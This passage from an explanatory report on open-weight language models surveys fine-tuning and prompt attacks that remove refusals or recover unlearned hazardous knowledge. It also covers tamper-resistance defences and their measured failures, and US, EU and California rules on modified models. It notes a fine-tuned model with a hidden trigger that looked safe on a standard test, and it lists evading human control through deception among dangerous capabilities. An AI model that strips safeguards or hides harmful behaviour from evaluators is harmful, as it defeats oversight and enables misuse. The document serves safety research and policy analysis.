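$$0.55 \times 0.05 \approx 0.03, \qquad 0.85 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04$$

and without safeguards

$$0.55 \times 0.95 \approx 0.52, \qquad 0.85 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81$$

Tests of only the shipped models would show almost no difference between them, although the larger one has far more hidden ability. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. This is strong evidence against relying on tests of shipped models as models improve, because hidden ability keeps growing while the shipped models' scores hardly change.

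The product is a crude estimate of danger. A model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so it would score 0.24 if it also answered 95 per cent of dangerous requests. The team warns that the estimate will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless substitutes.

The choice of attack also affects the result. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of a model's answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while erasing the refusal direction left quality about the same. A tester who tried only fine-tuning might underestimate how useful the altered model would be. FAR.AI acknowledges in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025) that the software offers only these two methods and small datasets, and invites others to extend it. *TamperBench* (2026) provides common scoring rules for a broader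 set of attacks and defences, including fine-tuning on harmless data and attacks in several languages.

### Altering a model to predict what prompts can do

Developers can also learn about a hosted model by changing its internals, even if its weights will stay private. Testers normally look for prompts that produce harmful answers, but they can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Che and colleagues note that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. They suggest attacking the model's weights or activations, much as engineers test a structure under a heavier load than they expect it to carry.

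Their experiment used 65 versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Each had gone through unlearning, training meant to erase a subject (here, hazardous biology) from a finished model. The team attacked each version in 11 ways, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much of the suppressed knowledge as the best prompt did. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it in 60 of the 65.

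If fine-tuning recovers very little, a developer therefore has some reason to expect that unfamiliar prompts will recover little too. But the five exceptions show that fine-tuning doesn't guarantee an upper limit on what prompts can recover. All 65 versions also came from a single model, and nobody knows how well the pattern holds for others.

### Budgets, later methods and outside testers

In the formula for release risk, *R_b* is the harm from the worst version that a budget *b* can buy. The gpt-oss study estimates it for a large budget and two kinds of harm. OpenAI's choice of budget was cautious. Pretraining and further training of the larger gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours on H100 GPUs. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is

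$$2{,}100{,}000 \times \$2 = \$4.2\text{ million}$$

so even a budget of $1 million would amount to nearly a quarter of the original computing cost. By Davidson's estimates, most useful fine-tuning needs less than 1 per cent. A test at this level is suitable for deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't reveal how much a person with $200 could achieve. Outside reviewers asked about attackers with few resources, and OpenAI clarified its assumptions about them but left cost estimates for later work.

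Testers can't account for methods that don't exist yet, whatever budget they choose. OpenAI describes its hacking results as probable lower bounds, since better software around the model could raise the scores. Wallace and colleagues add that their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. None of the several other methods they tried improved the hacking results by more than four percentage points, but an attacker in 2027 can use newer methods on weights released in 2025.

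Who runs the test also matters, because the company that wants to release the model has an interest in the result. OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and Daniel Kang, a co-author of the 2023 attack on GPT-4, to review its method. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details about the data, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. One result was a new test that used laboratory procedures unavailable online, so the model couldn't have memorised them.

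SecureBio also tested the altered model itself, which is a stronger check than reading about it. Still, OpenAI chose how to train that model, and outsiders can't repeat the training exactly because the company published only a general description. Anyone with enough money can now run a different attack on the public weights, but anything serious they find will come too late to affect the release.

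OpenAI had a clear basis for releasing gpt-oss because the altered model stayed below the High level in the test, but a newer model might not. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach that level if progress continues at a similar pace, and *TamperBench* notes that the best open models trail closed ones by only several months. A developer whose altered model failed the test would have to keep the weights private unless it found a safeguard that survives fine-tuning.

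### Training a model to resist retraining

Work on such safeguards began before the attacks of 2023. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) proposed training a public model so that it would be hard to adapt to a particular harmful task but would remain useful for its intended purpose. The method aimed to increase the computing power, data and skill an attacker needs, so it targets the premise that outsiders can alter a model with few resources. In the formula, it raises *c*(Δθ), the resources needed to make a change, but doesn't have to make the change impossible.

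Henderson's team used meta-learning, in which a model's training takes account of how the model will respond to later training. Developers usually use it to find weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, but the team wanted weights from which the model would learn one particular task slowly.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to modern chat models. They call their method TAR, for tampering attack resistance. It begins with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then looks for weights θ that solve

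$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{resist}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack. *L*<sub>resist</sub> is small if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and 𝔼 averages over different simulated attacks. *L*<sub>retain</sub> is small if the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activations stay close to their earlier values. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much each aim counts.

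In each round, the program fine-tunes the model on dangerous material for 64 updates, as an attacker might, and measures how much the model has learned. It then calculates what change to the attacked weights would reduce that learning, and applies the same change to the weights from before the attack, along with a correction that protects ordinary abilities. This shortcut avoids calculating how each starting weight affects the end of an attack, which may not be feasible.

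How well the defence worked depended on how it defined a failed attack. When Tamirisa's team trained the model to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply for the first few updates of an attack and then quickly fell, so the defence only delayed the attacker. The team got better results by training the model to be uncertain, so that after an attack it spread its predictions widely over possible next words in dangerous text. This kept the simulated attacker from making progress throughout the attack.

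They then tested the finished models, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 updates long. Without any defence, the model answered 70.5 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and guessing would give 25. TAR reduced this to 28.1 per cent before the attacks, and the average after them was 35.2. RMU, an earlier unlearning method, started at 31.2 per cent and averaged 64.9 after the attacks. As a share of the undefended model's margin over guessing, the attacked models had

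$$\frac{35.2 - 25}{70.5 - 25} \approx 22\%, \qquad \frac{64.9 - 25}{70.5 - 25} \approx 88\%$$

TAR also damaged knowledge the team wanted to keep. Accuracy on unrelated subjects fell from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent in the biology experiment, and by an average of 10.6 points across the biology, chemistry and computer security experiments.

The method did much less to protect refusals, which the 2023 attacks had removed. Across five kinds of fine-tuning attack, Llama 3 with its ordinary safety training complied with an average of 72.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 63.9 per cent for the TAR version. An attacker would probably still consider the lower rate a success. TAR also reduced the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

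Averages are also the wrong measure for an argument about the worst modified version, because an attacker who fails 25 times and succeeds once can use the model from the successful attempt. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR held up less consistently against parameter-efficient methods, such as LoRA, and against some attacks unlike those in its training. They show that a developer can patch particular weaknesses, and they expect later work to fix these without much difficulty. But a developer can't patch weights that people have already downloaded, so attackers can still exploit any weakness found after release.

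### How well the defences held up

Che and colleagues attacked eight unlearning methods, including TAR. The table gives results for the best version of each of five methods, with the original Llama 3 for comparison. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of WMDP biology questions answered correctly, before any attack and after the most successful attack of each kind. The last column shows the score before any attack on MT-Bench, a test of longer written answers.

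| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best attack on the model | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 3) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

As the first two columns show, representation rerouting lowered the model's score almost to the level of guessing, and the best prompt attack recovered only two points. Fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the lost score. All the fine-tuning attacks in this experiment used at most 16 updates and 128 examples, and a single update raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Unlearning had apparently hidden the knowledge instead of erasing it, much as safety training hides answers behind refusals.

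TAR resisted the attacks far better, but the model could barely write. Che and colleagues combine the removal of knowledge and the loss of usefulness in one score:

$$S = \frac{\big[W(M) - W(M')\big] - \big[U(M) - U(M')\big]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

*M* is the original model and *M*′ the version after unlearning. *W* is accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and *U* measures general usefulness, with half its weight on MT-Bench. A score of 1 means that the method reduced the model to guessing about hazardous biology and harmed nothing else. For TAR the result is

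$$S \approx \frac{(0.70 - 0.28) - (0.65 - 0.27)}{0.70 - 0.25} \approx 0.09$$

Representation rerouting scores 0.96. Tamirisa's team had used multiple-choice questions to measure what its biology model retained, but a model can answer those even if it can't write a coherent paragraph. Che's test of written answers revealed damage that the multiple-choice questions had largely failed to detect.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first circulated in December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues reached a similar verdict after examining TAR and an earlier defence called RepNoise. Peter Henderson, who had led the work on self-destructing models, was a co-author. The team cautions developers and policymakers against relying too much on such defences in their current state, and wants researchers to limit their claims to precisely defined attackers. One finding,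 as Dombrowski and colleagues summarise it, is that small differences in an attacker's training settings can be enough to remove a supposedly durable safeguard. The software from Dombrowski's team therefore searches for effective settings automatically.

RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise. In an appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024), its developers describe a stronger attack that defeats the method. They also found that how well the defence worked depended heavily on the random seed. With one seed, it lasted through three passes over the attacker's data, but with another it failed after one pass at the same setting.

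*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that results from a single seed can be misleading. It compares RepNoise with another defence, BECON, using a score on which lower means less harmful answers. In one test, RepNoise scored 15.7 and BECON 27.5 with the first seed. With two more seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6 both times, so a developer who tested only the first seed would have chosen the less reliable defence.

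Some defences also protect only against fine-tuning. They make it hard for a model to learn harmful behaviour, but a pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge, so they are of little use if an attacker can extract it without retraining the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried well-known techniques that involve no fine-tuning. On three sets of harmful requests, these raised the success rate against protected models from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. The wide range suggests that some defences are much better than others.

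These results suggest that fine-tuning can still easily remove the safety properties a model was tested for, even when safeguards are designed to prevent this. TAR comes closest to preventing it for hazardous knowledge, but it makes the model less useful to a degree that few developers would accept. The evidence that any defence can preserve refusals is even weaker.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

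Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model has already acquired. A developer can instead filter the pretraining data so that the model never acquires it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Deep Ignorance* as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open models. The case against testing models only as shipped rests on the premise that the tested property doesn't survive fine-tuning. If filtering works, that premise no longer holds, because the test measures missing knowledge rather than a refusal, and an attacker would have to teach the model that knowledge from scratch.

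Models filtered in this way have withstood 10,000 updates of malicious fine-tuning, compared with the 500 updates in most of the attacks on TAR and the 16 or fewer that undid ordinary unlearning. The number of updates is only a rough measure of effort, since an update can use more or less data. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 updates in O'Brien's study cost about $200. At that price, an update costs 2 cents and an attack of 500 updates about $10:

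$$\frac{\$200}{10{,}000} = \$0.02, \qquad 500 \times \$0.02 = \$10$$

These sums are far below the budget of at least $1 million that OpenAI assumed for its attacker. A safeguard that resisted a $200 attack would still be a large improvement on Llama 2-Chat, but that wouldn't show it could stop a well-funded group. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the cost of an attack changes with model size, so results from models with a few billion weights may not apply to much larger ones.

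OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company removed some hazardous material with filters it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had received the full amount. After the same training to remove refusals, the two did about equally well in biology. Halving a collection may leave most facts in place, because many documents repeat them, so this result doesn't contradict findings from stricter filtering, but it does show that a developer can't assume a filter has worked without testing the finished model.

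Wallace's team also saw a possible advantage in the result, since an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology if the reduced data hadn't held it back. But they didn't try restoring the filtered documents, which they list among the methods that might bring out more ability than they found.

Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant, although biologists will find it less useful. Fraud and harassment require mostly ordinary skills, such as writing a persuasive message, and no filter can remove those without ruining the model. Many of the requests in the 2023 tests involved harms of this kind.

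A filtered model can also work with dangerous information supplied in the prompt. If a user pastes in a scientific paper or a browser fetches one, a model that reads well may be able to explain it even if nothing like it was in the training data. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a browser for biology because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biology tests. Filtering therefore protects best against attackers who couldn't find the right documents themselves. A developer who relies on it needs to test the model with access to a search tool and the documents that were filtered out.

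## What laws and release policies did about later modification

OpenAI tested gpt-oss in altered form, though no law required it to. Lawmakers could require such tests, or make someone responsible for versions that appear after release. On 30 October 2023, the same month as most of the attacks on Llama 2, President Biden signed an executive order that already took later modification into account.

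### The US executive order of October 2023

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and performs very well at seriously dangerous tasks or "could be easily modified" to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added technical safeguards against these uses.

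A company therefore couldn't escape the definition by training its model to refuse. The words "could be easily modified" also covered skills that a model lacks at release but that someone could add without much effort. In the formula for release risk, the definition depended on *R_b* for a small budget *b*, not on *R*₀, but the order gave no figure for *b*. "Easily" might mean BadLlama's $200, or the $5,000 that Davidson's estimates imply for some improvements to a model of GPT-4's size.

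Three days later the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, linked the clause to fine-tuning. It explained that modifying a finished model may cost only a few hundred dollars and that people can easily train away the safeguards.

Companies developing such models had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their red teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on the tests. The reporting provisions didn't require a company to fine-tune its model before testing it, and they didn't block a release on the basis of any test result. A company could have reported an excellent refusal rate for a model that the order still classed as dangerous, because the classification didn't depend on refusals.

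The reporting duty also had a high threshold. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each training token, which for the largest Llama 2 gives

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23}$$

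or less than a hundredth of the general threshold. Meta wouldn't have had to report any of the Llama 2 models that researchers attacked that autumn.

The order set no rules for released weights but gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public, including on the risks of fine-tuning, and recommend a policy to the president. It named "the removal of safeguards within the model" as a substantial security risk and acknowledged that publishing weights can also bring substantial benefits.

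### The NTIA report and the order's revocation

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried out the inquiry. It received 332 comments in a consultation and then published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024.

NTIA found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restricting weights at the time or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model's risks substantially outweighed its benefits. Possible actions included licensing models before release and allowing the public to use only hosted versions. NTIA thought such restrictions would need strong evidence because they would heavily burden developers of open models.

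This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024. The fine-tuning attacks had shown that refusals were easy to remove, but the early studies of biological weapons had found that the models of the day gave little or no measurable help. Waiting for better evidence is still risky with released weights because, as NTIA accepted, an ability may be impossible to remove from circulation once an open model has it.

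NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. It used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it. If government testers found something dangerous in a closed model, they would have that long to respond. NTIA also wanted criteria for which models to test before developers publish their weights.

The plan requires enough lead time and a government able to use it. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond effectively to many of these risks. If open models trail closed ones by only several months, officials would have to detect an ability, establish that it was harmful and impose a restriction within that time. They would also need other countries to cooperate, since a developer elsewhere could publish a similar model. Testers might also miss the ability if they left a closed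 model's refusals in place.

NTIA also showed how quickly a size limit can go out of date. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was too small to meet the order's definition, but it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up a voluntary review in which the government can examine a new model for 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. Officials will decide which models qualify by measuring their cyber abilities in a classified process. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and its summary describes no special provision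 for released weights or fine-tuning.

A review before release matters most for a model whose weights will become public, because the government has few options afterwards. According to the same summary, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic could comply because it still ran the model, but Meta could not have suspended access to copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

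### The EU rule on modified models

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also assess and reduce that risk, even if the model is open-source. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

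The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of when this happens, the European Commission compares the computing used for the modification with the computing used to train the original:

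$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the modifier must also notify the Commission, assess that risk and reduce it. The Commission requires this because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, both the original provider and the modifier may then have duties.

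The one-third test applies only to outsiders. If the original developer keeps training its own model, the result counts as the same model no matter how much computing the training uses, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

Hosted fine-tuning is harder to classify, because the customer supplies the data and the company changes the weights. The Commission would decide case by case which of them had modified the model, and it regards control over the weights as a potentially important factor. That factor favours treating the hosting company as the modifier, which would leave it responsible for its customers' versions. The question affects most large developers, since Henderson and colleagues noted that by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to offer it.

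### BadLlama and the one-third guideline

BadLlama shows how far a typical fine-tuning attack falls below the guideline. The $200 budget of Gade and colleagues bought at most about 133 GPU hours, and Meta had used 368,640 to pretrain the original model. If GPU hours stand in for the number of operations, the attack used at most

$$ \frac{133}{368{,}640} \approx 0.04\%$$

of the original computing. The guideline's threshold would be

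$$\frac{368{,}640}{3} = 122{,}880 \text{ GPU hours}$$

which is more than 900 times BadLlama's maximum. GPU hours are an imperfect substitute, since processors differ in speed and don't always run at full capacity, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

Even a much richer attacker could stay below the threshold. In its test of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million, and $1 million would pay for just under a quarter of the computing originally used to train that model.

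The amount of computing used to modify a model is a sensible guide to how much new skill the change may add and how much new data the modifier should document. It is a poor guide to whether the model has lost its safeguards, since removing them can take only five updates. The Commission calls its computing criterion indicative, and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who used little computing to remove the refusals from a very capable model had become a provider. But its guidelines give no such example, and it expects few modifications to qualify at present.

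Lowering the threshold enough to include BadLlama would also impose a provider's paperwork on the many ordinary businesses that adapt a model using more than 0.04 per cent of the computing used to train the original. A criminal who retrained a model in private would be unlikely to notify EU regulators. The original developer is much easier to find, which is a practical reason to leave responsibility with the developer.

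Under the guidelines, the developer of a model with systemic risk remains its provider when someone else makes a small modification, and must keep assessing and reducing the risk. The Commission also rejects the argument that a model poses no systemic risk because its developer has added safeguards, which the US order similarly disregarded. If a provider's duties stop only at modifications it can't reasonably foresee, its assessment should include the foreseeable ones. The Commission doesn't state this conclusion in the guidelines, but it follows from the Commission's reasons for the threshold. A $200 attack that researchers have described publicly since 2023 is easy to foresee.

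By the estimate above, the largest version of Llama 2 used 8.4 × 10²³ operations, well below 10²⁵. These duties would therefore not apply to a model of its size unless the Commission designated it as a systemic risk on other grounds. Without that designation, the rules would not require either the developer or the person who removed the model's refusals to test the altered version for dangerous uses.

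The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A separate amendment bans AI systems that lack reasonable safety measures against producing child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images of identifiable people. Providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban also covers deployers who use a system to produce such material, which could include someone who first removed its safeguards.

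It is unclear whether a safeguard is "reasonable" under the ban if a user can remove it in an hour. A regulator could expect the developer of an open model to use something more durable, such as filtering the training data. The developer could reply that no available safeguard survives every modification, and that the law requires only reasonable measures. Mayer Brown doesn't discuss how the ban applies to models that users have retrained.

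### California's attempt to cover derivatives

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made a model's original developer responsible for many later versions. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its "derivatives" from causing critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

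Under SB 1047, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A copy that took more, at a cost above $10 million, became a new model with its own responsible developer. For a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, that limit equalled 30 per cent of the computing used in the original training, close to the one-third that the European Commission chose a year later. SB 1047 expressly gave the original developer a duty of care for altered copies below the limit, whereas in the EU that duty has to be inferred. The bill's shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, so developers who published weights could still meet it.

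Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. NTIA's comparison of Llama 2 and Llama 3 gives that objection some support. The objection is a reason to change the bill's threshold, but not to drop developers' responsibility for derivatives.

A year later Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Act counts a developer's own later fine-tuning towards its computing threshold but, unlike SB 1047, imposes no duty of care for derivatives made by others. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also focuses on the developers of the most capable models. A plan published under such a law may include tests on altered versions of a model,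 and outsiders can criticise the plan if it doesn't.

### Liability when a customer removes the safeguards

None of these rules settles who should compensate a victim after a customer removes a model's safeguards, by accident or on purpose. As Qi and colleagues noted, fine-tuning may break the causal link between the original developer and the harm, but only if nobody could have used the original model for the same purpose. Lermen and colleagues got past many of Llama 2-Chat's refusals just by rewording requests, so the original model can sometimes serve that purpose. If it would have given the same help, its developer couldn't easily blame the fine-tuning for the harm.

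There is a good case for holding the customer responsible, because the customer chooses the training data and the use, and can test the new model before anyone else relies on it. A tutoring company that skips this test has failed to do something it could have done. But a hobbyist who publishes an uncensored model may be anonymous or unable to pay, and a victim may never discover which version a criminal used.

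The liability and compulsory insurance that Gopal and colleagues proposed would compensate victims and give developers a financial reason to consider the risk before release. Victims can usually find the original developer, and a developer who publishes weights now knows that people will remove the refusals. But a developer can't monitor the users of released weights or withdraw the model, so liability for every later use would fall hardest on open developers, including those whose models add little to what criminals can already do. Limiting liability to harm that the model made substantially easier would be fairer, but courts would have to measure marginal risk, which researchers have found difficult.

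A company that hosts fine-tuning can usually inspect the data, the training and the finished model, so it has a weaker case than Meta for calling itself a bystander. If harmless data accidentally weakened the model's refusals, the company is also more likely than its customer to have known this could happen.

Contracts could settle some of this in advance. Qi and colleagues suggested that a licence for released weights might require anyone publishing a fine-tuned version to run the developer's safety tests first, or to include safety examples in the training data. Honest businesses would know what they had to do, and the developer would have a legal claim against any that ignored the terms.

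Licence terms are much less useful against a deliberate attacker, who can ignore them or cheat on the safety test. In one of Qi's experiments, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 4.2 per cent on the ordinary test, but 63.3 per cent when the researchers used a hidden trigger they had trained into it. The team accepted that no intervention would be perfect but argued that each would make misuse harder.

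### The 2023 dispute over releasing weights

Liability matters less if the developer never publishes the weights. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued for restricting the weights of highly capable models or giving people access in stages. Mozilla's joint statement on AI safety and openness, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, and Meta argued against these limits.

The fine-tuning attacks strengthened the case for restricting the release of weights. Gade and colleagues pointed out that a developer who publishes weights can no longer filter requests and answers, which leaves safety training as the only safeguard. They also noted that researchers often discover new abilities months after a model's release, and that criminals had had little time to learn what Llama 2 could do. Staged access lets a developer stop the release if early users find a serious problem, which is impossible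 once the weights are published.

The best argument against restricting release is that it has definite drawbacks, while the harm it would prevent was largely unproven in 2023. Restriction keeps control of the technology with a few companies and means independent researchers need their permission. It may also achieve little if another developer publishes a comparable model, which is why NTIA said restrictions would depend heavily on international agreement. Supporters of restriction can answer that evidence of serious harm may appear only after a dangerous model is public.

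Supporters of openness also see it as a way to make models safer. When Meta released Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues argued that collaboration with outside developers would improve the models and their safety. Research on safeguards partly supports this argument, since Arditi's and Che's teams both relied on published weights. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) cites other benefits, to competition, innovation and US geopolitical interests.

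The strongest objection is that releasing a fix after outsiders find a flaw may not stop people from using the flawed model. Most users of ordinary open-source software have a reason to install a repair, but a person who wants a model without refusals has no reason to install a safer version and can keep using the old one. A developer could also give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them, preserving some of the benefit to safety research. However, those researchers would need approval from the company they might criticise, and hobbyists and small businesses would get no access.

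The two sides could agree on every result of the 2023 experiments and still disagree about how much evidence of harm a restriction should require. OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss offers a compromise, in which a developer publishes the weights only if a deliberately altered version stays below a danger threshold set in advance. This allows open release of models that add little risk and gives developers a reason to withhold those that fail. But the developer controls the threshold, the test and the release decision unless a law assigns them to someone else.
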